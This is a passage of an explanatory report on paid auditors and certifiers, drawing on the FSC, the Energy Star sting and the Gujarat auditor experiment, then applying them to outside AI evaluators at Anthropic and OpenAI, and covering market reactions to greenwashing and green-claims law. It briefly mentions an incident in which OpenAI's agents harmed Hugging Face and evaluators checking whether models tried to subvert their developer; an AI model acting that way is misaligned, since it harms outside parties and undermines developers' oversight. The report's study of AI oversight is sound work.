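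## Eco-labels, certifiers and auditors paid by the firms they judge

The developers of forest offset projects choose and pay the outside auditors who check their baselines. Many environmental labels use the same arrangement, as do several plans for auditing AI developers. An experiment in India showed that this arrangement can fail badly and that better rules can fix much of the problem.

### From a standard to a label

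The label on a plank of certified wood depends on at least three organizations. A standard-setter, such as the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), writes rules for managing forests. An accreditor decides which firms are competent to inspect against those rules. The FSC's accreditor is Assurance Services International, a company the FSC set up. An accredited firm, called a certifier, inspects the forest. If the forest passes, its manager may sell the wood as certified. The manager chooses the certifier and pays its fee.

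This chain can break in several places. The rules may be too weak to help the forest, which is Wijen's means-ends decoupling. A forest manager can also look for a label with easier rules. European forest owners founded a rival scheme in 1999, now called the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification, and few shoppers know how the two labels differ. Inspectors see only part of a large forest on a short visit. A certifier that reports too many violations may lose the client. But rivalry between labels can do some good. Christine Overdevest (2010) found that industry-backed forest schemes tightened their rules when campaigners publicly compared them with the FSC's.

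The evidence on whether the FSC's label helps forests is mixed. In Indonesian Borneo, Daniela Miteva and colleagues (2015) compared villages in certified logging areas with similar villages in uncertified ones and estimated that certification had cut deforestation by 5 percentage points between 2000 and 2008. Joeri Zwerts and colleagues (2024) set up camera traps in 14 logging concessions in Gabon and the Republic of Congo and photographed more large mammals in the certified ones. But Allen Blackman and colleagues (2018) found no effect on deforestation in Mexico.

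All three results could be right. The FSC's rules mostly govern how companies log, for example by restricting hunting and the use of old logging roads. Certification also can't prevent deforestation where nobody was going to clear the forest. Careful companies may be more likely to seek the label, which would make it look more effective than it is.

### The gas-powered alarm clock

Energy Star, the US government's label for energy-efficient products, once had hardly any chain of certifiers and auditors behind it. The EPA launched the label in 1992 and later ran it with the Department of Energy. For *Energy Star Program* (2010), investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programmes for Congress, invented four manufacturers, set up websites and rented mailboxes for them, and applied for the label for 20 products that didn't exist.

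Energy Star approved 15 of the products, rejected 2 and had not decided on 3 when the investigation ended. It approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. It also approved a gas-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator, because an automated system found the energy figures plausible and probably nobody read the description. The maker's website for an approved "room air cleaner" showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. Real companies found two of the fake firms on Energy Star's list of partners and asked them for products.

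Only four of the 20 applications required verification by an outside body, and the requirement worked only when officials checked with that body. Officials rejected a ventilating fan after they contacted the trade institute that had supposedly tested it, and a light bulb because it lacked certification from a designated laboratory. The air cleaner needed to meet an outside safety standard, but officials accepted an e-mail in which the fake company vouched for itself. They never answered the fourth application, for a string of lights.

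GAO tested whether an applicant could get the label by lying, which doesn't show how many real manufacturers lied. It also didn't test the checks made after a product goes on sale. Some of those checks work. Manufacturers test their rivals' appliances, and their complaints led to the dispute over LG's refrigerators.

Energy Star changed its certification process after a report that Wendt calls embarrassing in *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement*. Since 2011, manufacturers have had to use a recognized laboratory and a recognized certifier. Fictitious products, such as an invented alarm clock, would now be harder to get certified, but manufacturers choose and pay their certifiers, which creates a different weakness.

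### Changing who hires the auditor

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Auditors had to visit three times a year, measure pollution in air and water, and report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The regulator could strike off dishonest auditors, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plants hired and paid the auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements.

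Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
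- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of those plants without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution under both sets of rules.

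| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings for airborne particles that auditors placed just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Readings that engineers found in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Average underreporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

"Just under" means between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants were within the limit for particles, but the engineers found 59 percent above it. Across all pollutants, about 44 percent of readings were actually over the limit, and auditors hid roughly two-thirds of these violations.

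Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more violations under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come simply from more honest firms joining the scheme. The improvement was incomplete, since auditors still placed far too many readings just under the limit.

Plants with the new audits also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit. The cut came mainly from the dirtiest plants and from water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. The size of the average cut also depends on a few extremely dirty plants that kept the old system. If the top 1 percent of readings are capped, the average cut falls to 0.11 standard deviations.

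Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat readings, a plant could add a bribe to the auditor's fixed fee, and if plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would still attract business. Reported pollution rose sharply at the plants with assigned auditors when the accuracy bonus began, which is some separate evidence for the bonus.

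As a simplified calculation, suppose an auditor gains *b* by hiding a violation, and engineers return to repeat a share *q* of readings. The auditor does better by being honest only if the penalty for getting caught is more than *b*/*q*, which is five times the gain when *q* is 20 percent. An auditor who cheats often is much easier to catch. If engineers repeat 20 percent of readings and the auditor fakes ten, the chance that they repeat at least one of the fakes is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 89 percent.

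Audit results also vary with who conducts the audit and who pays for it. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examines nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions in factories that supply global companies. Auditors reported fewer violations if they had audited the factory before, if they had less training or experience, if the team was all male, or if the factory paid for the audit. The auditors were not randomly assigned, so differences between factories may explain part of the pattern. But the result on payment agrees with the Gujarat experiment, and the result on returning auditors supports limiting how long an auditor keeps a client.

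### Four questions for an AI audit

The research suggests asking who selects an auditor, who pays, who rechecks the work and who may publish the findings. The first three questions come from the Gujarat study. Publication mattered less there because auditors reported to a regulator that could close a plant. AI developers rarely face a regulator with comparable power, so customers and legislators need to see an auditor's findings to act on them.

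Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to METR, one of the two non-profits that investigated the Hugging Face incident. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may question them in public without revealing the redacted material.

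Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it. METR is in a much better position than Gujarat's auditors were under the old system. It states on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no compensation for this work, although developers supply access and computing credits. On its *Updates* page, it reports about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. But Anthropic selected METR, and METR can't assess Anthropic's systems without the company's cooperation, so it could still fear losing access.

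METR also knows this client well, having published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. Short and colleagues' findings suggest bringing in a new evaluator, but few organizations can assess a frontier model, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. Adding a second evaluator would be better, because replacing METR would lose a year's knowledge of how Anthropic works.

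Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish. That tier includes SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, although Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Accenture has a partnership with Anthropic to sell services built on Claude, so it has a reason to want Claude to look safe.

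OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

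Security can justify some redactions. METR itself disclosed two security incidents in 2026, though it believes nobody obtained sensitive information. A useful compromise is to tell readers whether the missing material matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of risks inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, begins by stating that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was redacted.

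### Laws, pledges and an industry body

California's SB 53 relies on developers to design their own safety practices and on public bodies to verify what they claim. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) notes that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and concludes that California still needs to strengthen its system of evaluators. The success of any auditing law, including Illinois's SB 315, will depend on the strength of its own evaluators. If a law orders developers to commission an audit but lets them choose and pay any auditor, it will recreate the system that Gujarat's court set up in 1996.

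Two California bills introduced in 2025 proposed to regulate AI auditors and certifiers. Under SB 813, the state's attorney general would have licensed private organizations to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have received some protection in lawsuits. Developers could have chosen among the licensed organizations, so a lenient one might have attracted the most business. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct. A register would help clients avoid impostors, but Gujarat certified its auditors and most of their reports were still unreliable.

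The companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 pledged, according to Anthropic's summary, to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also discussed an industry standards body to test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the idea to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis based his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Members' fees fund FINRA, but a federal agency supervises it and brokers can't switch to a more lenient examiner.

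In the table, "open" means that the pledge or proposal, as described here, leaves the point unsettled.

| Scheme | Who selects | Who pays | Who rechecks | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | A central fund | Engineers, for 20% of readings | Auditors report to the regulator |
| Anthropic and METR | Anthropic | METR's funders, while Anthropic supplies access | Open | METR, with limited redactions |
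| White House accord | The company | Open | Open | Open |
| Standards body, if it copied FINRA | The body | Member companies | A federal agency | The body |
| SB 813, as introduced | The developer, from licensed organizations | Open | The attorney general, who could revoke a licence | The certifier, in reports to the state |
| AB 1405, as introduced | The client | The client | A state agency, after complaints | The auditor reports to the client |

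Anthropic's arrangement does best on publication and fairly well on payment. None of the AI schemes has adopted Gujarat's random assignment or its routine rechecks. Rechecks would be easier to add. A public body could pick a fifth of an evaluator's completed tests and ask another organization to repeat them, paid for from a fund to which every developer contributed. Random assignment is harder because a specialist in biological weapons can't replace one who studies deception.

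### Auditing without an agreed standard

Auditors in Gujarat knew that the limit for particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. There is no agreed limit on how much risk an AI model may pose, so it is fair to ask what an AI auditor should audit against. The terms of access are also unsettled. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means. They add that evaluators often get limited access, information and time.

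Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial answer, which is for evaluators to try to verify or disprove the developer's own safety claims. At OpenAI, for example, Apollo will assess the claim that models have not tried to subvert the company during internal use. Evaluators can search the company's records for such attempts without agreeing on an acceptable level of risk. But a developer may choose claims that are easy to support, so evaluators should be free to add their own, especially about dangers the developer has left out.

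Many useful checks don't require a standard of acceptable risk. For example, an auditor can establish whether a developer ran a test, which version of the model it used and whether the published result matches the records. An exact standard is also not enough by itself. Energy Star had precise efficiency requirements, but its officials approved the alarm clock because they didn't check the facts.

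Evaluators who stay inside a company can also see what happens between official tests. Gujarat's plants knew when their auditors were coming and could run their pollution controls just for the visit. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the related argument that tests of a finished AI model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

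Getting a company to act on a bad report is a harder problem. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including mandatory fixes. In the year before the Gujarat experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants, so plant managers had good reason to care what an auditor found. An AI developer that ignores its evaluator may face only criticism.

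Legislators could apply part of this audit design to AI now. They could require that someone other than the developer choose the auditor, that auditors be paid from a central fund, and that their work be rechecked, because none of these measures depends on what the auditor measures. These reforms should make auditors report more honestly on AI developers, but Gujarat's plants cut their pollution because a regulator was prepared to act on the reports.

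## How investors, customers and the public react to exposure

Bad publicity can cost a company money even if no regulator acts. Investors may sell its shares, customers may leave and staff may resign. Economists have mostly studied investors, who tend to react little to an accusation of greenwashing but strongly to news that a regulator is investigating.

### How an event study works

An event study estimates how much a piece of news moved a company's share price. The researcher uses past prices to work out how the shares usually move with the market, then uses that pattern to predict their return on each day around the news. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the predicted one, and the cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days.

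Suppose a company's shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the market, and a newspaper accuses the company of greenwashing on day 0.

| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.2% | −1.0% |
| 0 | −0.5% | −0.6% | −3.6% | −3.0% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.5% | −0.5% |

The cumulative abnormal return is −4.5 percent, a loss of $450 million for a company worth $10 billion. But share prices also move for no visible reason. If the abnormal return has a standard deviation of 1.5 points a day, the standard deviation over three days is 1.5 × √3, or 2.6 points. By the usual statistical standard, the shares would have to fall by 5.1 points before the researcher could rule out chance. Averaging 90 such events would reduce that threshold to about half a point, which is why most studies pool many companies.

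If insiders sell before the newspaper publishes, part of the fall happens before the period the study measures. If the company announces poor earnings on the same day, the researcher may attribute the resulting fall to the accusation. Longer windows include slower reactions but also more unrelated price movements. Over 60 days, the standard deviation in this example would be 11.6 points. The fall also reflects both the fines and the lost business that investors expect.

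### Accusations and investigations

*Restoring Trust in Sustainable Finance* (Schultz, Senn and van 't Klooster, 2024) studied 90 greenwashing events at large banks and asset managers between 2021 and 2024. Over the three days around each event, shares fell by an average of 0.9 percent more than expected. They fell by 6.5 percent when a supervisor opened an investigation and 5.3 percent when one raided the company. Critical reports, protests, complaints and lawsuits had no significant effect.

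The German asset manager DWS is the best-known case. On 1 August 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published claims by its former head of sustainability that DWS had greatly exaggerated how responsibly it invested. The shares barely reacted. On 25 August investors learned that American and German regulators were investigating, and over five days the shares fell 17.0 percent more than expected, a loss of about $1.37 billion. They fell another 12.6 percent when the German authorities raided DWS the following year. The first loss was about 70 times the $19 million that DWS eventually paid an American regulator over the greenwashing.

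Schultz and colleagues conclude that investors punish greenwashing only when they expect a supervisor to act. The allegation was the same on both dates, so its seriousness can't explain the difference. But investors also learned from the investigation that two regulators took the whistleblower seriously. The averages also rest on few cases. Only five allegations in the data went through several stages, and the figures for investigations and raids include DWS itself. The study's publisher, Finanzwende, campaigns for stricter financial supervision, which the conclusion supports.

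Evidence from other industries is similar. *What drives stock market reactions to greenwashing?* (Dorfleitner, Eckberg and colleagues, 2025) examined 296 allegations against large European companies, almost none of them in finance. It excluded allegations that coincided with earnings reports or takeovers. The average abnormal return over 11 trading days was 0.7 percent, which was not significantly different from zero. More than half of that average came from a single company whose shares rose 122.5 percentage points more than expected.

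Some companies' shares did lose value. Companies with less than €5 billion in assets did about 5 points worse than larger ones, and those accused of breaking rules or legal standards did about 4 points worse than those accused over their operations. The researchers' score for how badly each company had misled people had no detectable connection with its share price. Investors seem to have worried more about legal trouble than about deception.

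These effects faded over longer windows, which Dorfleitner and colleagues take as a sign that the reaction is short-lived. They may be right, but a lasting loss would also have been harder to detect over 61 days than over 11, because abnormal returns varied twice as much.

Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues, in *Greenwashing*, found an average abnormal return of −0.63 percent. According to *The cost of greenwashing*, a summary by the investment commentator Klement, a company's shares fell about 2.5 percent after its first reported incident. They partly recovered after two or three months, but were still down about 0.6 percent after six. Later incidents had less effect. Klement thinks this is because investors have already stopped trusting the company after a credible accusation. A simpler explanation is that later accusations contain less new information.

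### Fines or lost reputation

Economists estimate the cost of a company's lost reputation by subtracting its legal penalties from its loss in market value. If a company loses $100 million in value and pays $90 million in fines and damages, lost reputation accounts for at most $10 million of the loss.

*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, leaving very little loss to attribute to reputation. The sample covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, but the researchers could document fines for only 148, according to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis and extended it to more recent cases. Shares fell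 less in the newer data, and the reputational penalty was again insignificant.

The reaction to accounting fraud is very different. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* found that companies that misstated their accounts lost over 7.5 times as much through damaged reputation as through legal penalties.

The likely reason is that different people are harmed. Investors and suppliers who can't trust a company's accounts will demand better terms or go elsewhere. People who live downwind of a factory may never have bought anything from it, so they have no business to withdraw. Greenwashing falls between the two, because the pollution harms strangers while the claim misleads customers. DWS had exaggerated a quality that some of its clients were paying for, which may be why its loss was so much larger than its fine.

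### Customers and innocent bystanders

Customers can punish only the greenwashing they notice. *Misleading Consumers with Green Advertising?* (Schmuck, Matthes and Naderer, 2018) reports experiments in which people recognized false environmental claims as greenwashing and thought less of the brand. They didn't recognize vague claims as greenwashing, even if they knew a lot about the environment. This may be one reason vague claims were common in the stores TerraChoice surveyed.

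Customers seem to mind when companies promise more than they deliver. In American Customer Satisfaction Index data from 2008 to 2016, customers were less satisfied with companies whose policies on green products went further than their actions. The gap between policy and action explained the lower satisfaction better than a low level of action did. The effect was weaker for companies with a reputation for competence, so people may forgive a broken promise from a company whose products they like.

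Honest companies may suffer as well. Darke and Ritchie (2007), in *The Defensive Consumer*, found that people who had been fooled by one advertisement became more suspicious of later ones, including those from other companies.

Volkswagen's emissions scandal had a similar effect on a much larger scale. The company's shares lost about a third of their value in the two trading days after the EPA's notice in September 2015, although much of that must have reflected expected fines and recalls. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2019) estimates that the scandal also reduced the value consumers placed on the other German carmakers' vehicles by an average of $2,057, and those carmakers' annual sales by 34.6 percent. An earlier version of the paper put their lost US sales at about 105,000 vehicles, worth $5.2 billion.

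Those sales fell for more than one reason. Some buyers gave up on diesel, while others switched from Volkswagen to another German make, which partly offset the fall. Bachmann and colleagues attribute most of the decline to distrust, and internet searches and comments on Twitter support this explanation. Buyers who distrusted Mercedes-Benz in 2015 may have been partly right, since in 2020 its maker, Daimler, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle American allegations that its diesels had cheated too.

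### Developers without a share price

Nobody can run an event study on OpenAI's shares for the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI has no publicly traded shares. Anthropic had none until 19 November 2026. Google, Meta and Microsoft are publicly traded, but most of their business is in products other than AI models. If AI models made up 5 percent of a company's value and an incident reduced that part by a tenth, the shares would fall by 0.5 percent, which is well within a normal day's movement.

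The closest substitute for an OpenAI share price is that of SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate that has invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI. On 14 September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, Euronews' *SoftBank shares plunge as calls grow to slow AI development* (2026) linked a fall in SoftBank's share price to such calls. Even if that is correct, shareholders may have expected slower growth without feeling misled.

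SoftBank's shares also move too much to be a good measure of how investors react to exposure. They fell 14.48 percent on 20 November, according to NDTV Profit's *SoftBank Dips 16% To Log Worst Day In Two Years*, amid doubts about the returns on AI investment. On 4 December they swung from a 15 percent gain to a 10 percent loss. If the standard deviation of their abnormal returns were 5 percentage points a day, they would have to fall by about 17 percent over three days for the drop to be statistically significant.

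### The two share offerings

Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above its announced range of $70 to $78 (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) describes a lawsuit the company faced at the time, in which advocacy groups alleged that it and other developers had knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Investors still paid more than Anthropic had expected. They might have paid even more without the allegation, but there was no earlier market price for comparison.

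On 24 November Anthropic's shares fell below $83. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* cites worries about high valuations, the cost of data centres, sales by insiders and cheaper competitors, but not safety. The shares lost 6.6 percent that day while the Nasdaq Composite index lost 1.4 percent, according to finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Fell Again* (2026). Anthropic had only three earlier days of trading, too few to estimate a normal return, so the difference of 5.2 points can't be called an abnormal one. Dorfleitner and colleagues estimated normal returns from 100 days of trading, which Anthropic won't have until about April 2027.

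Outside shareholders would have little control over Anthropic even if its share price clearly fell. Its co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes, and a trust elects four of the seven directors, so other shareholders can sell their shares but can't replace the board. A fall would still hurt the founders and employees, who own shares, and this may put more pressure on the company than outside shareholders can.

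OpenAI has postponed its own offering, but the delay is not clearly a penalty. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported on 29 June, before the July incident, that the company might wait for a higher valuation. In September, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) linked the wait to safety concerns.

By December OpenAI was planning to list in the first half of 2027. It had also cut its private fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion, and its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) attributes the cuts to weaker investor interest than the company had expected. Some of those investors may have worried about safety, but AI shares were falling generally, so the lower valuation doesn't measure the incident's effect.

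### Revenue after the July incident

Anthropic's revenue was 47 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, which suggests that the Hugging Face incident did not frighten businesses away from frontier AI in general. If it had, Anthropic should have suffered along with OpenAI, much as BMW suffered along with Volkswagen.

Anthropic's published figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.5 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. Growth slowed from about 143 percent to 47 percent, which weakens the evidence against a penalty. The slowdown doesn't show that there was one, though, because fast-growing companies usually slow down as they get bigger. As with a forest offset, the answer depends on what would have happened otherwise, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

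OpenAI is a private company, and its figures are less certain. Ryan's *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness* reports that Brockman, the company's president, said annualized revenue rose 70 percent in the third quarter and business with companies doubled. *SoftBank Aktie*, an article on a German stock-market site, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that annualized revenue was about $50 billion in late November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below plan. The newspaper blamed the weak start of the model GPT-6.2. Yet Axios had reported in September that the figure was already close to $70 billion. Because these reports differ by about $20 billion, outsiders can't use them to detect the effect of one incident.

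Business customers may also react slowly. A company with a year's contract can't easily leave right after a scandal, and one that has built its software around one model may tolerate a lot before switching. Some of the lost business might therefore appear months later, when it is easier to attribute to something else.

Researchers could do better with daily usage figures for several developers, but they would have to choose the comparison carefully. Suppose OpenAI loses 10 percent of its usage after an incident, and a rival loses 4 percent because the incident makes people distrust it too. Comparing the two would suggest that OpenAI lost only 6 points. If OpenAI's lost customers all moved to an equally large rival instead, the difference would be 20 points, twice the actual loss. Bachmann and colleagues had to separate the same two effects, distrust of all German cars and switching between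 them.

### Staff and public opinion

Employees can punish a developer too, and they know more than customers about whether its claims are true. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling highly capable models, resigned in May 2024. He complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic soon afterwards. A developer that depends on a few specialists may fear such departures more than a week of bad publicity.

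Senior researchers often change employers, and the ones who leave in protest get most of the attention. A fair test of whether an exposure drives researchers away would count departures from safety teams before and after it, and compare them with departures from other teams and other developers. Similarly, a poll that finds widespread distrust of AI companies after an incident shows a change only if someone asked the same question beforehand.

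### When the victims are not customers

A business that uses an AI model to write code loses nothing if the same model could also help a stranger make a weapon. OpenAI's agents would have harmed Hugging Face whether or not it had ever paid OpenAI.

The size of a possible catastrophe weakens the penalty further, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. Suppose a developer worth $1.25 trillion has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the expected loss to shareholders is at most $12.5 billion. The remaining loss, at least $87.5 billion, falls on people who had no say in the decision and may own no shares.

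Some misleading claims will probably hurt developers more than others. A developer that promised to keep its customers' files private and then leaked them could expect to lose business quickly, as companies do after accounting fraud. One that exaggerated its protection against biological weapons might lose very little unless a regulator stepped in, even if the exaggeration was much more dangerous.

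Event studies will become useful for studying AI developers once more of them have traded publicly for long enough, at least for news that investors didn't expect. These studies measure what investors think a failure will cost the company, so a steady share price after a safety failure is not evidence that the failure was harmless.

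## How the law penalizes misleading environmental claims

Investors worry about a greenwashing investigation partly because it can end in a fine. In most countries, a regulator can win such a case without proving that the company lied. It has to show that a claim was likely to mislead ordinary customers or, under some laws, only that the company lacked enough evidence for it.

### What a claim conveys

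The FTC explains how it judges environmental claims, with examples, in its *Guides for the Use of Environmental Marketing Claims* (2012), known as the Green Guides. The 2012 text still applied in July 2026. The guides aren't legally binding, so the FTC must still prove that a company broke the federal ban on deceptive practices. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it matters to their decisions. A company can break the law without intending to mislead anyone.

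The FTC judges an advertisement by its net impression, which is what the whole advertisement conveys to a reasonable member of its audience. One example in the guides shows a laser printer in a bird's nest, surrounded by forest, with the words "Buy our printer. Make a change." The advertisement makes no explicit environmental claim, but the FTC thinks people would take it to mean that the printer has far-reaching environmental benefits, which the seller almost certainly couldn't prove. In another example, a maker raises the recycled content of a rug from 2 percent to 3 percent and labels it "50% more recycled content than before." The arithmetic is correct, but buyers would probably think the increase was large.

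Omissions can also create a false impression. Suppose a company sells carbon offsets based on methane capture at a landfill, but state law already requires the landfill to capture its methane. The FTC considers the sale deceptive because the methane would have been captured anyway. A regulator can win a case like this by showing that the company left out one fact, without weighing everything else it omitted, as researchers must when they measure selective disclosure.

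Materiality is usually easy to show, because companies rarely pay to advertise things that customers don't care about. British law has a similar test, which Mondaq's *Moving At Pace* (2026) describes as whether a practice is likely to make the average consumer take a decision she would not have taken otherwise.

### Evidence before the claim

A firm must have adequate evidence for a factual claim when it makes the claim, a requirement called substantiation. Under the Green Guides, the evidence must support every reasonable interpretation of the claim. If a company advertises bathroom tiles with "20% more recycled content", some buyers may think this means more than the company's older tiles, and others may think it means more than a rival's. The company needs evidence for both comparisons unless it makes clear which one it means.

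The FTC often expects scientific evidence, such as tests that qualified people conducted objectively with methods their profession accepts. Under a policy it adopted in 1984, the amount of evidence it requires depends partly on what experts consider reasonable, how much the evidence would cost and what would happen if the claim were false. A claim that could get someone hurt therefore needs better support than one about recycled paper.

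This rule is both more lenient and stricter than TerraChoice's "no proof" rule. A company can keep its evidence private, where TerraChoice's researchers would not have found it. But the evidence must exist when the advertisement appears, so a company can break the law with a claim that turns out to be true. *Greenwashing Update* (Riley, 2025) criticizes Canada's rules on these grounds. The rule is hard on a company whose untested claim happens to be true, but shoppers can't tell that claim from one based on measurements.

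A company that uses an outside certificate must still be able to support whatever the certificate conveys to buyers. In one of the FTC's examples, a "Certified Non-Toxic" seal is deceptive because industry members can veto changes to the certifier's standards, even though outsiders hold most of its board seats.

### Puffery and ambition

Lawyers call a boast, such as "the best coffee in the world", puffery if ordinary buyers wouldn't take it as a statement of fact. The FTC and courts generally ignore puffery, although courts have no precise rule for recognizing it.

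In 2022 a federal court in New York dismissed a customer's lawsuit against the shoemaker Allbirds. The judge treated a line about the company's sheep living "the good life" as puffery. The customer also argued that Allbirds had used a poor method to calculate its shoes' carbon footprint, but Allbirds had told buyers what the method covered. A company that picks a weak measure and describes it accurately may be hard to sue, even if researchers would reject the measure.

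Context can lead authorities to treat a boast as a misleading statement. In 2025 German prosecutors did so with the asset manager DWS's claim that ESG principles were "an integral part of our DNA". The phrase sounds like puffery, but DWS was selling investments partly on the strength of its ESG procedures, so clients had reason to think it described how the firm worked.

Promises are harder to judge, because a company with a 2050 target can't miss it for decades. Newer laws deal with this by requiring the company to have a credible plan today.

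### What Europe bans

*Directive (EU) 2024/825 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) required all EU member states to apply new consumer law rules from 27 September 2026. The rules ban some practices outright, so an authority doesn't have to show that they misled anyone. These include the unsupported generic claims, home-made labels and offset-based product claims described earlier. A company can't call its packaging "climate-friendly" unless it can demonstrate recognized excellent environmental performance, for example with an official eco-label. It can still say that it made the packaging entirely with renewable energy, if that is true, because the claim is specific.

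Under the European rule, authorities judge claims about future environmental performance case by case. To make such a claim, a company needs public commitments and a detailed, realistic plan with measurable targets, deadlines and resources. An independent expert must check its progress regularly, and consumers must be able to read the findings. A promise of "net zero by 2050" with no such plan would fail. These requirements resemble the trigger, action, deadline and evidence that a coder would look for in an AI developer's safety framework, but the European rule also requires resources and an independent expert.

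The European Commission proposed a second law, the Green Claims Directive, in March 2023. It would have set detailed rules on the evidence for environmental claims and required independent verification. In June 2025 the Commission threatened to withdraw the proposal over an amendment that it said could affect about 30 million very small businesses, according to Packaging Insights' *EU may revoke “greenwashing” directive, NGOs call for consumer protection*. The final negotiations never took place.

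On 4 November 2026 the Commission listed the proposal among those it intends to withdraw within six months. Legal 500's *The Green Claims Directive Is Dead* (2026) treats it as already withdrawn, but Loyens & Loeff's *ESG Update* (2026) explains that it remains formally pending until the Commission completes the withdrawal procedure. The withdrawal does not affect the bans that took effect in September. Miljö & Utveckling's *EU behåller regler mot greenwashing* (2026) reports that they would continue under the Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November.

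If the withdrawal goes ahead, Europe will have strict rules about how companies word environmental claims but no common rules for proving them, so authorities in two countries could accept different evidence for the same claim.

### Britain's fines and Canada's retreat

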